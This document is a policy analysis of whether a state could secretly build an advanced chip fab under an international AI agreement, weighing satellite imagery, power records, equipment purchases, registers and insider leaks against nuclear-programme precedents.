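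Outside analysts published details of Behjatabad within a year of the first clearing. At Fordow, they took at least five years to identify the tunnel entrances. Analysts now find digging much faster, but pictures of it still don't establish what it is for.

### Whether detection can keep pace with concealment

The past record may also be a poor guide if hiding a programme becomes easier. Allison and Herzog explored this with their model, in which detection starts 30 points ahead of concealment.

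In the model, the concealment score rises smoothly, up to a maximum of 120 points, because commercial progress in AI and manufacturing could replace scarce experts and conspicuous equipment. The detection score rises in steps, by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh. The chance of catching a programme depends on the gap between the two scores and never falls below 10 percent. The model assumes a 5 percent chance each year that some state attempts a secret weapons programme.

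They used the model to simulate ten years at three speeds of concealment. They ran it again with a "moonshot", a crash programme that adds 12, 10 and 10 points to detection in the first, third and sixth years.

| Doubling time for concealment | Undetected attempts in ten years, ordinary upgrades | With the moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.17 | Almost 0 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 |

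In the model, a 5 percent annual chance of an attempt means an average of half an attempt per decade. With ordinary upgrades, about a third of attempts escape detection at the slowest growth rate and four-fifths at the fastest. At the slowest rate, concealment overtakes detection after a little over six years. The moonshot prevents this but makes almost no difference at the fastest rate.

The results get worse if states try more often when they think they won't be caught. Allison and Herzog let the yearly rate of attempts rise up to fourfold once concealment is far enough ahead of detection. At the fastest speed, this gives an average of 1.44 undetected attempts in ten years, or a 76 percent chance of at least one. The moonshot helps more in this case, but still leaves an average of 0.90 undetected attempts.

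The slowest scenario assumes that AI levels off at about the ability of a capable graduate student, but the best models have already passed that level. The fastest scenario isn't necessarily right either. Nobody has shown that a state's ability to hide a plant grows in step with AI, which can't make the building smaller or stop its workers from talking. AI also helps the people who search satellite images and trade records.

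The model has selection bias too. Allison and Herzog support the 5 percent figure partly by counting secret efforts uncovered since 1991. They list four, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, then drop Iraq and North Korea because those began earlier. The remaining two, over 34 years, give a rate of about 6 percent a year, but this counts only efforts that were discovered. If searchers had missed half of all attempts, the true rate of attempts would be twice as high. They also leave out Libya, and counting it as a third new effort would raise the figure to nearly 9 percent.

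The model's starting point also looks too favourable to the searchers. Under its formula, a 30-point lead makes detection practically certain, so almost none of the risk falls in the first few years. Iraq's programme before 1991 and the years Kangson went unrecognised suggest that detection has never been that reliable.

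## Would satellite images or electricity use reveal a hidden chip fab?

Satellites would very probably photograph a hidden fab, and its electricity use would be too large to miss. But someone looking at the pictures or the power records might not realise it was a fab, because many lawful factories are as big and use as much power. A centrifuge plant can look ordinary too, but it is much smaller and needs very little electricity.

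### How a fab compares with the nuclear sites

| | Fordow | Natanz | Al Kibar | Advanced fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 3,250 m² planned for centrifuges | 60,000 m² for centrifuges | Roughly 2,000 m² on the ground | Around 100,000 m² or more |
| Power | About 0.1 MW for 3,000 centrifuges | About 1.4 MW for 50,000 centrifuges | About 25 MW of heat, if it had run | Around 100 MW of electricity |
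| Water | Little | Little | River water for cooling | Over 10,000 m³ a day |
| Cost | Not public | Not public | Not public | Over $10 billion |
| Workforce | Not public | Not public | Not public | A few thousand, plus up to 10,000 builders |
| Building time | 4 to 9 years | 3 years to the first pilot centrifuge | Over 6 years, unfinished | 3 to 4 years |
| Lawful plants of the same kind | A few dozen at most | A few dozen at most | Very few | Hundreds, but only a handful for frontier AI chips |
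| Lawful sites that look similar | Military tunnels | Large factories and warehouses | Plain industrial buildings | Display factories, data centres and other big plants |
| Source | Albright and colleagues, NTI | Albright and Hinderstein | US officials, and NTI on Yongbyon | Round industry figures |

The figures in the fab column are for a single leading-edge plant, and real plants can differ from them by a factor of two or more. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all of the most advanced chips, began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. TSMC had long experience and could buy what it needed openly, so a country working in secret would probably take longer.

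Nobody has published budgets or staff lists for the nuclear sites, so any comparison of scale is rough. The National Research Council estimated several hundred people for an entire secret weapons programme, and one fab employs several times as many.

A centrifuge plant needs little space. The planned hall at Fordow was a tunnel 250 metres long and 13 metres wide. From the spacing of machines on an early drawing, Albright and colleagues calculated that the plant could hold about 3,024 centrifuges, in 18 cascades of roughly 168. A fab needs about thirty times the floor area of that hall. Building one inside a mountain would take an enormous amount of digging, and analysts noticed even the heap of rubble at Fordow.

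### The electricity for 3,000 centrifuges

A centrifuge plant's electricity use can be estimated from the National Research Council's example plant, where each centrifuge produces 5 separative work units a year and each unit takes 50 kilowatt-hours.

- 3,000 centrifuges × 5 units × 50 kilowatt-hours = 750,000 kilowatt-hours a year
- 750,000 kilowatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 86 kilowatts

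That is less than 30 watts per centrifuge, less than an old-fashioned light bulb uses. *Summary of Report*, by Albright, Pabian and Stricker, says Iran had installed 8,300 centrifuges at Natanz by September 2009. At the same rate, they would draw about 240 kilowatts.

Early centrifuges do less work than the Council's example (Iran's first model managed perhaps one unit a year) and use more electricity for each unit. These differences partly cancel out, because a machine that does a fifth of the work at five times the energy per unit draws the same power. In a pessimistic case, where early machines did the full 5 units a year but used ten times as much electricity for each, the 3,000 centrifuges would draw about 860 kilowatts. Air conditioning and lighting would add to either figure.

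A 100-megawatt fab draws more than 1,100 times as much power as the basic estimate for Fordow's centrifuges, and more than 100 times as much as the pessimistic estimate. An electricity company could supply the centrifuges without noticing anything unusual, but it would have to plan years ahead to supply a fab, which would probably need its own substation and high-voltage lines.

Nearly all the electricity a factory uses ends up as heat, so this fab would also have to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat, four times what a reactor like the one at Al Kibar gives off. The Council considered a 250-megawatt reactor practically impossible to hide, and two or three fabs on one site would release about as much heat.

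### Easy to see, hard to recognise

A satellite picture of a fab would be fairly cheap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives commercial prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending partly on resolution. At the lowest price, photographing a country of a million square kilometres once would cost about $15 million. A government with its own satellites could photograph it repeatedly.

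Identifying a building in a satellite image is harder than obtaining the image. American analysts looked at the building at Al Kibar for at least a year without recognising it as a reactor, even though it stood in open desert with few other large buildings nearby. A fab on an industrial estate would be surrounded by other large buildings, which could make it harder to identify.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe say a technology has high distinguishability if outsiders can easily tell its permitted uses from its forbidden ones. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) discusses two of their examples. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and look different from civilian buildings. But a fermenter looks the same whether it is making beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

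Daley puts AI computing clusters between these two. Thousands of chips need power, cooling and a building, so a cluster is fairly easy to see. But the same cluster can be used for permitted research, commercial products or military work. Fabs seem to belong there too. A satellite picture can show a large factory with a lot of cooling, but not whether the wafers inside will become car chips or AI chips.

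An agreement could avoid part of this problem by requiring states to declare every fab. Inspectors could then exclude the declared fabs from their search, and any other fab they found would be a violation, whatever chips it made. Nuclear inspectors already benefit from a similar rule. Baker points out that an unreported facility is much more suspicious when the state had a duty to report it.

So the hundreds of lawful fabs are less of a problem if states have to declare them. The search would still turn up other buildings that look like fabs. Declarations also wouldn't help outsiders spot a secret production line inside a declared fab. Iraq did something similar when it hid its nuclear work in buildings next to ones it had declared.

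A fab is hard to distinguish from some other facilities by its electricity use, just as it is in satellite images. Its demand is high, and it stays flat because the fab runs around the clock, whereas most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, data centres, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also have flat demand. They cite a US government count of 137 American cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, which is close to the demand of a fab.

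Searchers would also have to get the electricity records. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a foreign government could obtain grid data through espionage or use devices to measure activity on the grid. They note that economists have used China's energy consumption to question its reported growth. But that was national consumption, and a single 100-megawatt factory would be too small to notice in the total for any large country, so searchers would need records for individual sites or districts.

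Electricity use also reveals less about a fab than about a data centre. Wasil and colleagues think investigators could use a data centre's energy use to make a rough estimate of how much computing it has done. There is no similar conversion for a fab, because a plant making memory chips and a plant making AI processors can draw the same power.

A builder could avoid leaving power records by generating electricity on site instead of drawing it from the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten note that this may soon look normal, as governments encourage data centres to supply their own electricity. But generating 100 megawatts takes large gas turbines with exhaust stacks, which show up in satellite images. The builder could instead put the factory beside an existing power station, a trick that Wasil and colleagues mention for data centres.

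Heat is difficult but not impossible to hide. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a data centre's owner could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. A fab's owner could do the same, although 100 megawatts of heat would noticeably warm a small river.

### One hidden fab among 5,000 buildings

Hidden fabs would be hard to identify partly because they would be very rare. Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when almost none of the sites it checks are hidden fabs.

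Suppose a country has 5,000 buildings large enough to hold a fab, not counting declared fabs, and exactly one of them is a hidden fab. Analysts search satellite images with a program that catches 95 percent of fabs and wrongly flags 2 percent of other buildings.

The program would probably flag the fab, but it would also wrongly flag 2 percent of the other 4,999 buildings, or about 100. The chance that any one flagged building is the fab is 0.95 divided by 100.93, or just under 1 percent.

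The analysts then check the flagged buildings against electricity records. This test identifies 80 percent of fabs and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings, so about one of the 100 buildings that aren't fabs remains flagged.

| Stage | Chance that the fab is on the list | Innocent buildings on the list | Chance that a listed building is the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 100% | 4,999 | 0.02% |
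| After the image test | 95% | About 100 | 0.9% |
| After the power test | 76% | About 1 | 43% |

Neither test is good enough alone, but together they narrow 5,000 buildings to about two. Using both leaves a 24 percent chance of missing the fab, because a building stays on the list only if it tests positive on both.

Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more fabs. If the image test caught every fab, the chance that a flagged building is a fab would rise only from 0.94 to 0.99 percent. Cutting the share of other buildings it wrongly flags from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would raise that chance to almost 9 percent.

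A long list would also be hard to check on the ground. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. According to Daley, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. At seven a year, inspectors would need more than fourteen years to visit the buildings that the image test flagged. Later missile treaties between the two countries set annual quotas of 10 to 28 inspections, Baker reports. Even at 28 a year, the visits would take more than three and a half years, about as long as it takes to build a fab. Only two buildings were left after the power test, and inspectors could visit both within a year under any of these limits.

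The 43 percent figure depends on the tests being independent, meaning that the power test is no more likely to flag a building wrongly if the image test has already done so. This assumption is probably too optimistic. A factory for display screens has clean rooms, heavy air conditioning and steady power use, so both tests could easily flag it wrongly. Suppose that 20 of the 100 false alarms are factories like this, and the power test flags them all. The list would then contain about 21 buildings that are not the fab, and the chance that a listed building is the fab would fall to about 3.5 percent.

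The example also assumes that there is a hidden fab to find. If searchers think there is only a one-in-ten chance that one exists, a building flagged by both tests is about 7 percent likely to be a fab, even if the tests are independent. A good tip beforehand would therefore help a great deal, by shrinking the list of candidates or making it more likely that the list contains a fab. In the nuclear cases, analysts usually had a hint of this kind before satellite images led them to a site.

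### What a search for data centres found

Nobody seems to have measured how well satellites can detect hidden fabs. The nearest evidence comes from data centres, the buildings that house AI chips. In 2025 Joshua Clymer released a program that classifies buildings as data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

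The program missed only four data centres, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster. The sample contained no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might find some in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

A 100-megawatt fab is ten times that threshold, but Koopmanschap and Barten report only how many data centres the program found, not how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. As the invented example shows, whether a search is practical depends largely on the number of false alarms.

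Data centres may also be easier to recognise than fabs, because they need an unusual amount of cooling for their size. A 10-megawatt data centre fits in about 2,000 square metres, so it gives off about 5 kilowatts of heat per square metre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American figures showing that 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would therefore be unusual.

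A fab doesn't stand out in this way. If it spreads 100 megawatts over 100,000 square metres, it gives off about 1 kilowatt of heat per square metre, a fifth of the data centre's figure. Cooling towers are also common on buildings that large. A program trained to look for too much cooling on too small a building could therefore miss a fab.

Analysts would need other clues for fabs, which usually have a nitrogen plant, tanks for gases and chemicals, a large water-treatment works, and equipment that cleans the exhaust air. Together these might be fairly distinctive, but display factories need many of the same things. It would also be difficult to train a program to recognise the most advanced fabs, because so few exist.

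Even for data centres, the visible clues vary from place to place. The Federation of American Scientists lists pale, flat roofs, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with large round fans as signs of a data centre. A similar building surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse. But the substation may be indoors in hot countries, and many chillers are indoors in any country. The Federation concentrated on data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings and show no clear signs.

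Outsiders also get help from the owners of data centres. The research group Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of the largest data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that researchers find sites through news, satellite images and their own earlier work, then consult building permits and company disclosures for the details. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports the group's warning that some sites, especially those below 100 megawatts, are too obscure to appear in news or existing databases. The owner of a secret fab would publish no such permits or disclosures, or would publish false ones for a different kind of factory.

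Clymer's results come from data centres that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment makes detection considerably harder. They can't fully rule out hidden data centres with the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, although they think hiding one that large would be difficult. At their rate of 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, such a data centre would draw about 100 megawatts, the same as a fab.

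Baker, Kulp and colleagues also give satellites a secondary role. Their 2025 paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, proposes six largely independent ways to check how states use AI chips, including monitoring devices, whistleblowers and national intelligence, and lists satellite images separately as a less robust supplement.

Satellites would probably help most while a fab was under construction. The clean-room floor is typically a thick concrete slab full of holes that let air flow down through the room. The roof later hides the slab, so the timing of a picture would matter, as it did at Natanz. Analysts can now follow a building site in daily pictures.

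But they usually start doing so only once they are interested in the site. A builder could also put up a roof early or reuse an existing factory, as North Korea did when it installed its centrifuges in an old fuel workshop at Yongbyon. Reuse would be harder for a fab, which needs a floor that hardly vibrates, though a disused display factory might already have much of what a fab needs.

### Could a country build one in secret at all?

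Koopmanschap and Barten judge frontier fabs too large and complex to build in secret today. They also point out that few companies supply the industry. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins memory to processor. A secret builder would have to buy from these companies without anyone noticing or find a replacement for each one.

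This is mostly an argument that nobody could build the fab, not that a satellite would spot it. It seems right for now, because no country can independently supply everything on that list, and making the chips in secret would take more than a large building with enough electricity.

If dangerous AI came to need less computing power, a smaller or less advanced fab might be enough to make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still think such a fab would be larger and easier to detect than the data centre it supplied, so hidden data centres would become the bigger problem first.

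Whether the fab would be easier to detect than a data centre is less certain. It would probably be the larger building, but analysts recognise data centres by their unusual cooling as well as their size, and a fab lacks that clue. A less advanced fab would also resemble more lawful ones, since most of the world's fabs make older kinds of chip. If it drew 20 megawatts rather than 100, it would still be above the size at which Clymer's program found every data centre, but many more ordinary factories use that much power.

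## Would equipment purchases reveal a hidden chip fab?

Purchases would probably give the best early warning of a hidden fab today. Only a few companies make the machines a fab needs, and a fab has to keep buying parts and materials after it opens. But lawful fabs buy most of the same goods, so an unusual order might suggest that someone was building a fab but not show where it was. Purchases will also give less warning as China learns to make the machines itself.

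### Do the nuclear conditions hold for fabs?

Purchases helped expose nuclear programmes in North Korea, Syria and Libya partly because few buyers had a lawful reason to want centrifuge or reactor parts. Many of the parts needed an export licence, so officials had a chance to see the order. Intelligence services could also penetrate the supply network, as they did with A. Q. Khan's.

Most equipment purchases would be weak evidence of a hidden fab, because lawful fabs buy the same machines. Hundreds of lawful fabs need etching machines, for example, so one more order means very little. EUV lithography machines are the exception, because only a handful of companies buy them. Each costs about $250 million, and the most advanced weigh 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML, their only supplier, told Reuters that it had never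 sold one to a customer in China. An EUV machine in an unexpected place would therefore be much stronger evidence than North Korea's aluminium tubes were.

Buyers have found ways around export controls on chipmaking tools. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes several. A Chinese fab that said it made only older kinds of chip could import all Western tools except a few, such as EUV machines. A buyer could also have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. An American company could not export an etching chamber from the United States to an advanced Chinese fab, but it could sell the fab one made in Malaysia as long as no American took part. Licence records might show that a tool had entered the country, but not which building it ended up in. North Korea's purchases likewise did not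 reveal which building the equipment went to.

The main suppliers are large, lawful companies, so a government on good terms with them could ask for their sales records and wouldn't need to infiltrate anything. Second-hand dealers are harder to follow. Two people with knowledge of China's secret EUV project told Reuters that the project took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. Tracing those parts would be much more like tracing the Khan network.

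### What a fab buys, and keeps buying

A fab builds a chip in layers by repeating a cycle dozens of times. A deposition machine lays a thin film on the silicon wafer, and another machine coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid. A lithography machine then prints a pattern on the photoresist, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film. Inspection machines check for defects along the way.

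Many fabs print their patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older technology than EUV. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put ASML's share of the immersion market at 98.7 percent, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). The light sources in DUV machines come mainly from ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist for immersion machines, according to James's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026).

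| What a fab buys | Main suppliers | When |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML only | Once, then parts and servicing |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, with 98.7% | Once, then parts and servicing |
| Deposition and etching machines | A few American and Japanese companies, and a growing number of Chinese ones | Once, then parts and servicing |
| Inspection machines | Mainly the American company KLA | Once, then parts and servicing |
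| Photoresist | Mainly Japanese companies | Continuously |
| Silicon wafers | About five companies for the largest size | Continuously |
| Gases and chemicals | Many companies | Continuously |

The main difference from a centrifuge plant, shown in the right-hand column, is that a fab would soon be in trouble without outside supplies. North Korea went on to build thousands of centrifuges after its foreign purchases largely stopped in the 2000s. Patel and colleagues estimated that if the United States cut Chinese fabs off from all tools and servicing with any American content, they would be severely handicapped within six months, or would stop working altogether.

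That estimate comes from analysts who wanted tighter controls, and not everyone agrees with it. The US Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would end maintenance, software updates and spare parts for ASML machines already in China. Critics of the bill say Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the machines, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). This work has already started in China, where Reuters reported that about 100 recent graduates were taking apart and reassembling lithography components, each at a desk with a camera recording the work.

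Servicing could also provide useful information. According to IO+, more than 300 DUV machines are probably running in Chinese fabs, and ASML is usually said to earn between $1 billion and $1.5 billion from servicing in China. The engineers who service the machines know where each one is and may be able to tell how heavily the fab uses it. The MATCH Act, if passed, would make advanced chips harder to produce in China, but it would also end foreigners' regular contact with the machines. A government that wanted to monitor fabs rather than stop them might prefer to keep the service contracts.

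### How much could one missing machine make?

A hidden fab could be smaller than the 100-megawatt plant in the satellite comparison. To estimate roughly how much a single EUV lithography machine could produce, suppose that it exposes 100 wafers an hour on average, that each wafer needs 15 EUV exposures, and that a finished wafer yields 30 working AI processors.

- 100 wafers × 8,760 hours = 876,000 exposures a year
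- 876,000 ÷ 15 = 58,400 finished wafers
- 58,400 × 30 = about 1.75 million processors

Making advanced chips with DUV alone is possible, but it is slower because the fab has to expose the same layer several times, and the chips would be less powerful. If each wafer needed 60 immersion exposures and yielded only 10 working processors, one machine could expose enough wafers for about 146,000 processors a year.

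These are round numbers, and a real fab would fall short of them. It would also need many other tools, a source of fast memory and probably a spare lithography machine. Still, one lithography machine could make enough chips for thousands of clusters at the 16-H100 cut-off that Scher and colleagues proposed.

An inventory of lithography machines would have to be almost perfect. If China has 300 immersion machines and inspectors account for 99 percent of them, the three missing machines could make more than 400,000 processors a year.

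Materials would be harder to track than machines. Each exposure uses roughly 2 millilitres of photoresist, so an EUV machine running all year would need about 1,750 litres. A smaller operation making 100,000 processors a year would need only about 100 litres, which would fit in the boot of a car. Photoresist usually spoils within about a year, so the fab would have to keep reordering. But a front company could place orders that small without attracting much attention, especially if it also supplied lawful fabs.

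### China's own lithography machines

A state that made all its own chipmaking tools would leave no trail of imports. China is trying to reach that point. In 2026 it began producing immersion DUV machines, with the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna leading the work, according to a source cited in a Reuters report, which The Straits Times published as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026). Aishengna was founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital, but it has no website and has published nothing about its operations.

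Reports disagree about how many machines China is making. The Straits Times reported a plan for about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported at the end of July that Aishengna had already delivered its first five. In September TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that a company called Yuliangsheng would make 12 by the end of the year. Yuliangsheng's and Aishengna's machines may be the same ones, since the Reuters source said Yuliangsheng's team had joined Aishengna, and company and recruitment records show that the two companies share an address.

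By the rough calculation above, the difference between five machines and 12 would be about a million processors a year if the machines worked as well as ASML's, which they don't yet. Chipmakers are testing them on simpler chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, still relies on ASML. JP Morgan's analysts said in a note quoted by The Straits Times that making a handful of machines is not the same as making ones fit for high-volume manufacturing.

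The AI Futures Project forecast in June that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. A few machines under test don't refute that, though they suggest China could get there sooner. But a secret fab wouldn't have to be commercially viable, so a government that badly wanted unmonitored chips could tolerate machines that broke down often and wasted most of their wafers.

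The Chinese machines also still contain foreign parts, which can be hard to track. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses made by the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. TrendForce relays a suggestion that the lenses could have come from China's second-hand market. If both statements are true, Zeiss's sales records would show only sales to ASML, and someone would have had to track each lens after ASML sold the machine to find out where it went.

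China is further behind in EUV. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines, and it filled nearly an entire factory floor. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype to commercial chips, but China already knows that the method works.

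In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that Chinese EUV machines were in development but gave no timetable, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that a Chinese start-up has shown a 15-watt EUV light source with 90 percent domestic components. ASML's commercial machines use light sources of several hundred watts, and a weaker source exposes wafers more slowly.

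The prototype is a test of whether purchases reveal a secret project, since it needed export-restricted parts, including some from Japan's Nikon and Canon. But the public learned of it from people who knew about the project, most of a year after the machine was finished. Governments may have learned of it earlier from the purchases, as they did with North Korea, but nobody has said so.

Looking only for EUV machines would miss some AI chip production. Chinese fabs already make Huawei's Ascend AI chips on DUV machines, at higher cost and with more waste. Huawei has also filed patents on quadruple patterning, which etches lines several times to pack transistors more tightly. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) says this method may let Huawei make advanced chips without EUV, though it is unclear whether it can produce the most advanced ones.

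### What purchases revealed about Huawei's fabs

Analysts have used purchases and company ties to investigate chip factories linked to Huawei. In 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars American companies from selling to it without a licence. Huawei then built up a network of chipmaking companies under other names, according to Patel and colleagues, who drew on reporting by Bloomberg and Nikkei Asia and on a letter from a US House committee.

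They estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. If purchases by SMIC and the memory maker CXMT were added to the network's, only TSMC would buy more. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. A new buyer of that size is very hard to miss, even when its orders are split among several companies.

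Patel and colleagues also traced who controlled the companies and looked at satellite pictures of their sites. Pengjin High-Tech, which was not on the Entity List, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker that was on the list. Elsewhere, SMIC had linked two of its buildings with an overhead track that carries wafers. One building was on the list and made advanced chips, while the other could import tools for making older chips.

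This suggested, but didn't prove, that companies were using unlisted fabs to obtain tools for listed ones. Patel and colleagues reasonably suspected that the two SMIC buildings were sharing tools or wafers over their bridge, but they had no record of a particular tool or wafer crossing it. They also described their chart of Huawei's companies as incomplete, and the $7.3 billion is an estimate rather than a total of known invoices.

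Company ties can remain in dispute for years. Reuters describes the toolmaker SiCarrier, from which Yuliangsheng emerged, as backed by Huawei, but Huawei denies any affiliation, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc also quotes Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, who says Huawei plays "a project management role" in China's DUV effort. A company can manage a project without owning the other companies involved, so ownership records alone would understate Huawei's influence.

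The Huawei network was easier to uncover than a hidden fab would be. No treaty banned these factories or required China to declare them, and many of the purchases were legal. The companies hid who was behind a fab more than the fab itself. Analysts could find the buildings in satellite pictures but had more trouble establishing what each one made and where its tools had come from. A state breaking an agreement would also try to hide the building, and would probably spend far less than $7.3 billion a year.

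### What monitors would have to count

Baker lists procurement monitoring among the methods nuclear verification uses beyond declared facilities. For AI, he outlines a system of accounts for cutting-edge chips, with checks for attempts to move chips to undeclared places or tamper with them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips and their supply chain rather than trying to spot secret data centres. One reason is that developers can increasingly spread a training run over many sites, so there may be no single large building to find, whereas the supply chain has fewer places to watch.

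Scher and colleagues describe how states would account for their chips. Each state would have 120 days to register the type, quantity, location and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts from them without permission.

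The draft also calls for export controls on the equipment and materials used to make chips. These would limit sales to countries outside the agreement but wouldn't track machines already inside a member state. A similar register of lithography machines would do more to prevent a hidden fab. The rule about broken chips would be especially useful here, because China's EUV project took parts from old machines, and Chinese auction sites were still selling used ASML lithography equipment in October 2025. The register would have to cover scrapped machines, lenses and light sources as well as working machines.

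Doing the same for materials would be harder. A large lawful fab that finishes 100,000 wafers a month, each with 15 EUV exposures, makes 18 million exposures a year. One percent of its annual photoresist would cover 180,000 exposures, enough for 12,000 wafers, or about 360,000 AI processors. A fab can easily lose 1 percent through spills, cleaning and failed wafers, so inspectors probably couldn't tell a small diversion from ordinary waste, though photoresist accounts might still reveal a large one.

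A state that expected to sign an agreement could also set machines aside beforehand and leave them out of its first declaration. ASML's delivery records would be the best check on this, so the register would depend on Dutch cooperation. The Dutch government is wary of American control over ASML's trade. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper's website, People's Daily Online, reports that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" in December 2026. He objected to one country imposing controls on another, so the Netherlands might be more willing to accept a register it had negotiated itself.

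ASML's records don't cover machines that China makes. There may be only 5 to 12 of those so far, so if an agreement began now, inspectors could try to register each one before many more were built. If it began after several years of production, inspectors would have to rely on the records of companies like Aishengna, which has published none.

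## Would insiders, inspectors or the chips themselves reveal a hidden fab?

Insiders are the most likely of the three to reveal a hidden fab, because thousands of people would have to build and run it. Inspectors could probably confirm in a single visit that a building was a fab, but someone would first have to tell them where to look, and a government would have to let them in. The chips could reveal the fab only if an outsider got hold of one.

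### What would the workers know?

People revealed nuclear secrets both on purpose and by accident. The exile group NCRI had contacts who knew about the building work at Natanz, and a Syrian official kept photographs of the reactor at Al Kibar on his computer. In both cases, foreign governments were already worried about a nuclear programme and understood why such information mattered.

A fab needs up to 10,000 builders and then a few thousand staff, compared with several hundred people for a secret weapons programme. Baker and colleagues point out that putting a data centre underground or under water means involving more people, any of whom might talk. The same should apply to hiding a fab.

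But most of these people would see nothing wrong, because making chips is a normal, respectable job. An engineer would know that the plant was a fab but not that the government had left it off a declaration, and a builder might not even know it was a fab. Exile groups may also have little reason to watch chipmaking. The NCRI publicised nuclear sites partly because the sites alarmed foreign governments, and a new chip factory would not alarm those governments unless a treaty had banned it.

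China's secret project to build an EUV lithography machine is the closest thing to a test of whether insiders would reveal a hidden fab. People who knew about the project told Reuters, so secret chipmaking work can leak, even from China. But the story came out most of a year after the team finished the prototype.

### How small chances add up

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, calculated how long large groups could keep a secret. He assumed that everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, either deliberately or by accident. He also assumed that each person's chance is independent of what the others do. If N people know the secret for t years, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is then:

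1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

This is a slightly simpler version of Grimes's formula, which gives somewhat lower results for large groups.

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals that whistleblowers exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gave the lowest estimate, about 4 in a million per person per year, because he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff as knowing about it. The FBI case, which involved about 500 people, gave 245 in a million, about 60 times higher.

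The number of people at a fab would change as builders left and staff arrived. A *Correction* published five weeks later adjusted Grimes's formula for groups that change size. The simpler version only requires adding up the years each person spends on the project. A fab with 10,000 builders for three years and then 3,000 staff for two would total 36,000 person-years.

| Who could expose the secret | Person-years | p = 4.09 in a million | p = 3 in 100,000 | p = 2.45 in 10,000 |
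|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people in a nuclear programme, over five years | 1,500 | 0.6% | 4% | 31% |
| Everyone who builds or runs the fab, over five years | 36,000 | 14% | 66% | Over 99% |
| Only 100 people who know the fab is undeclared, over five years | 500 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 12% |

The middle value of p is a round number between Grimes's two estimates.

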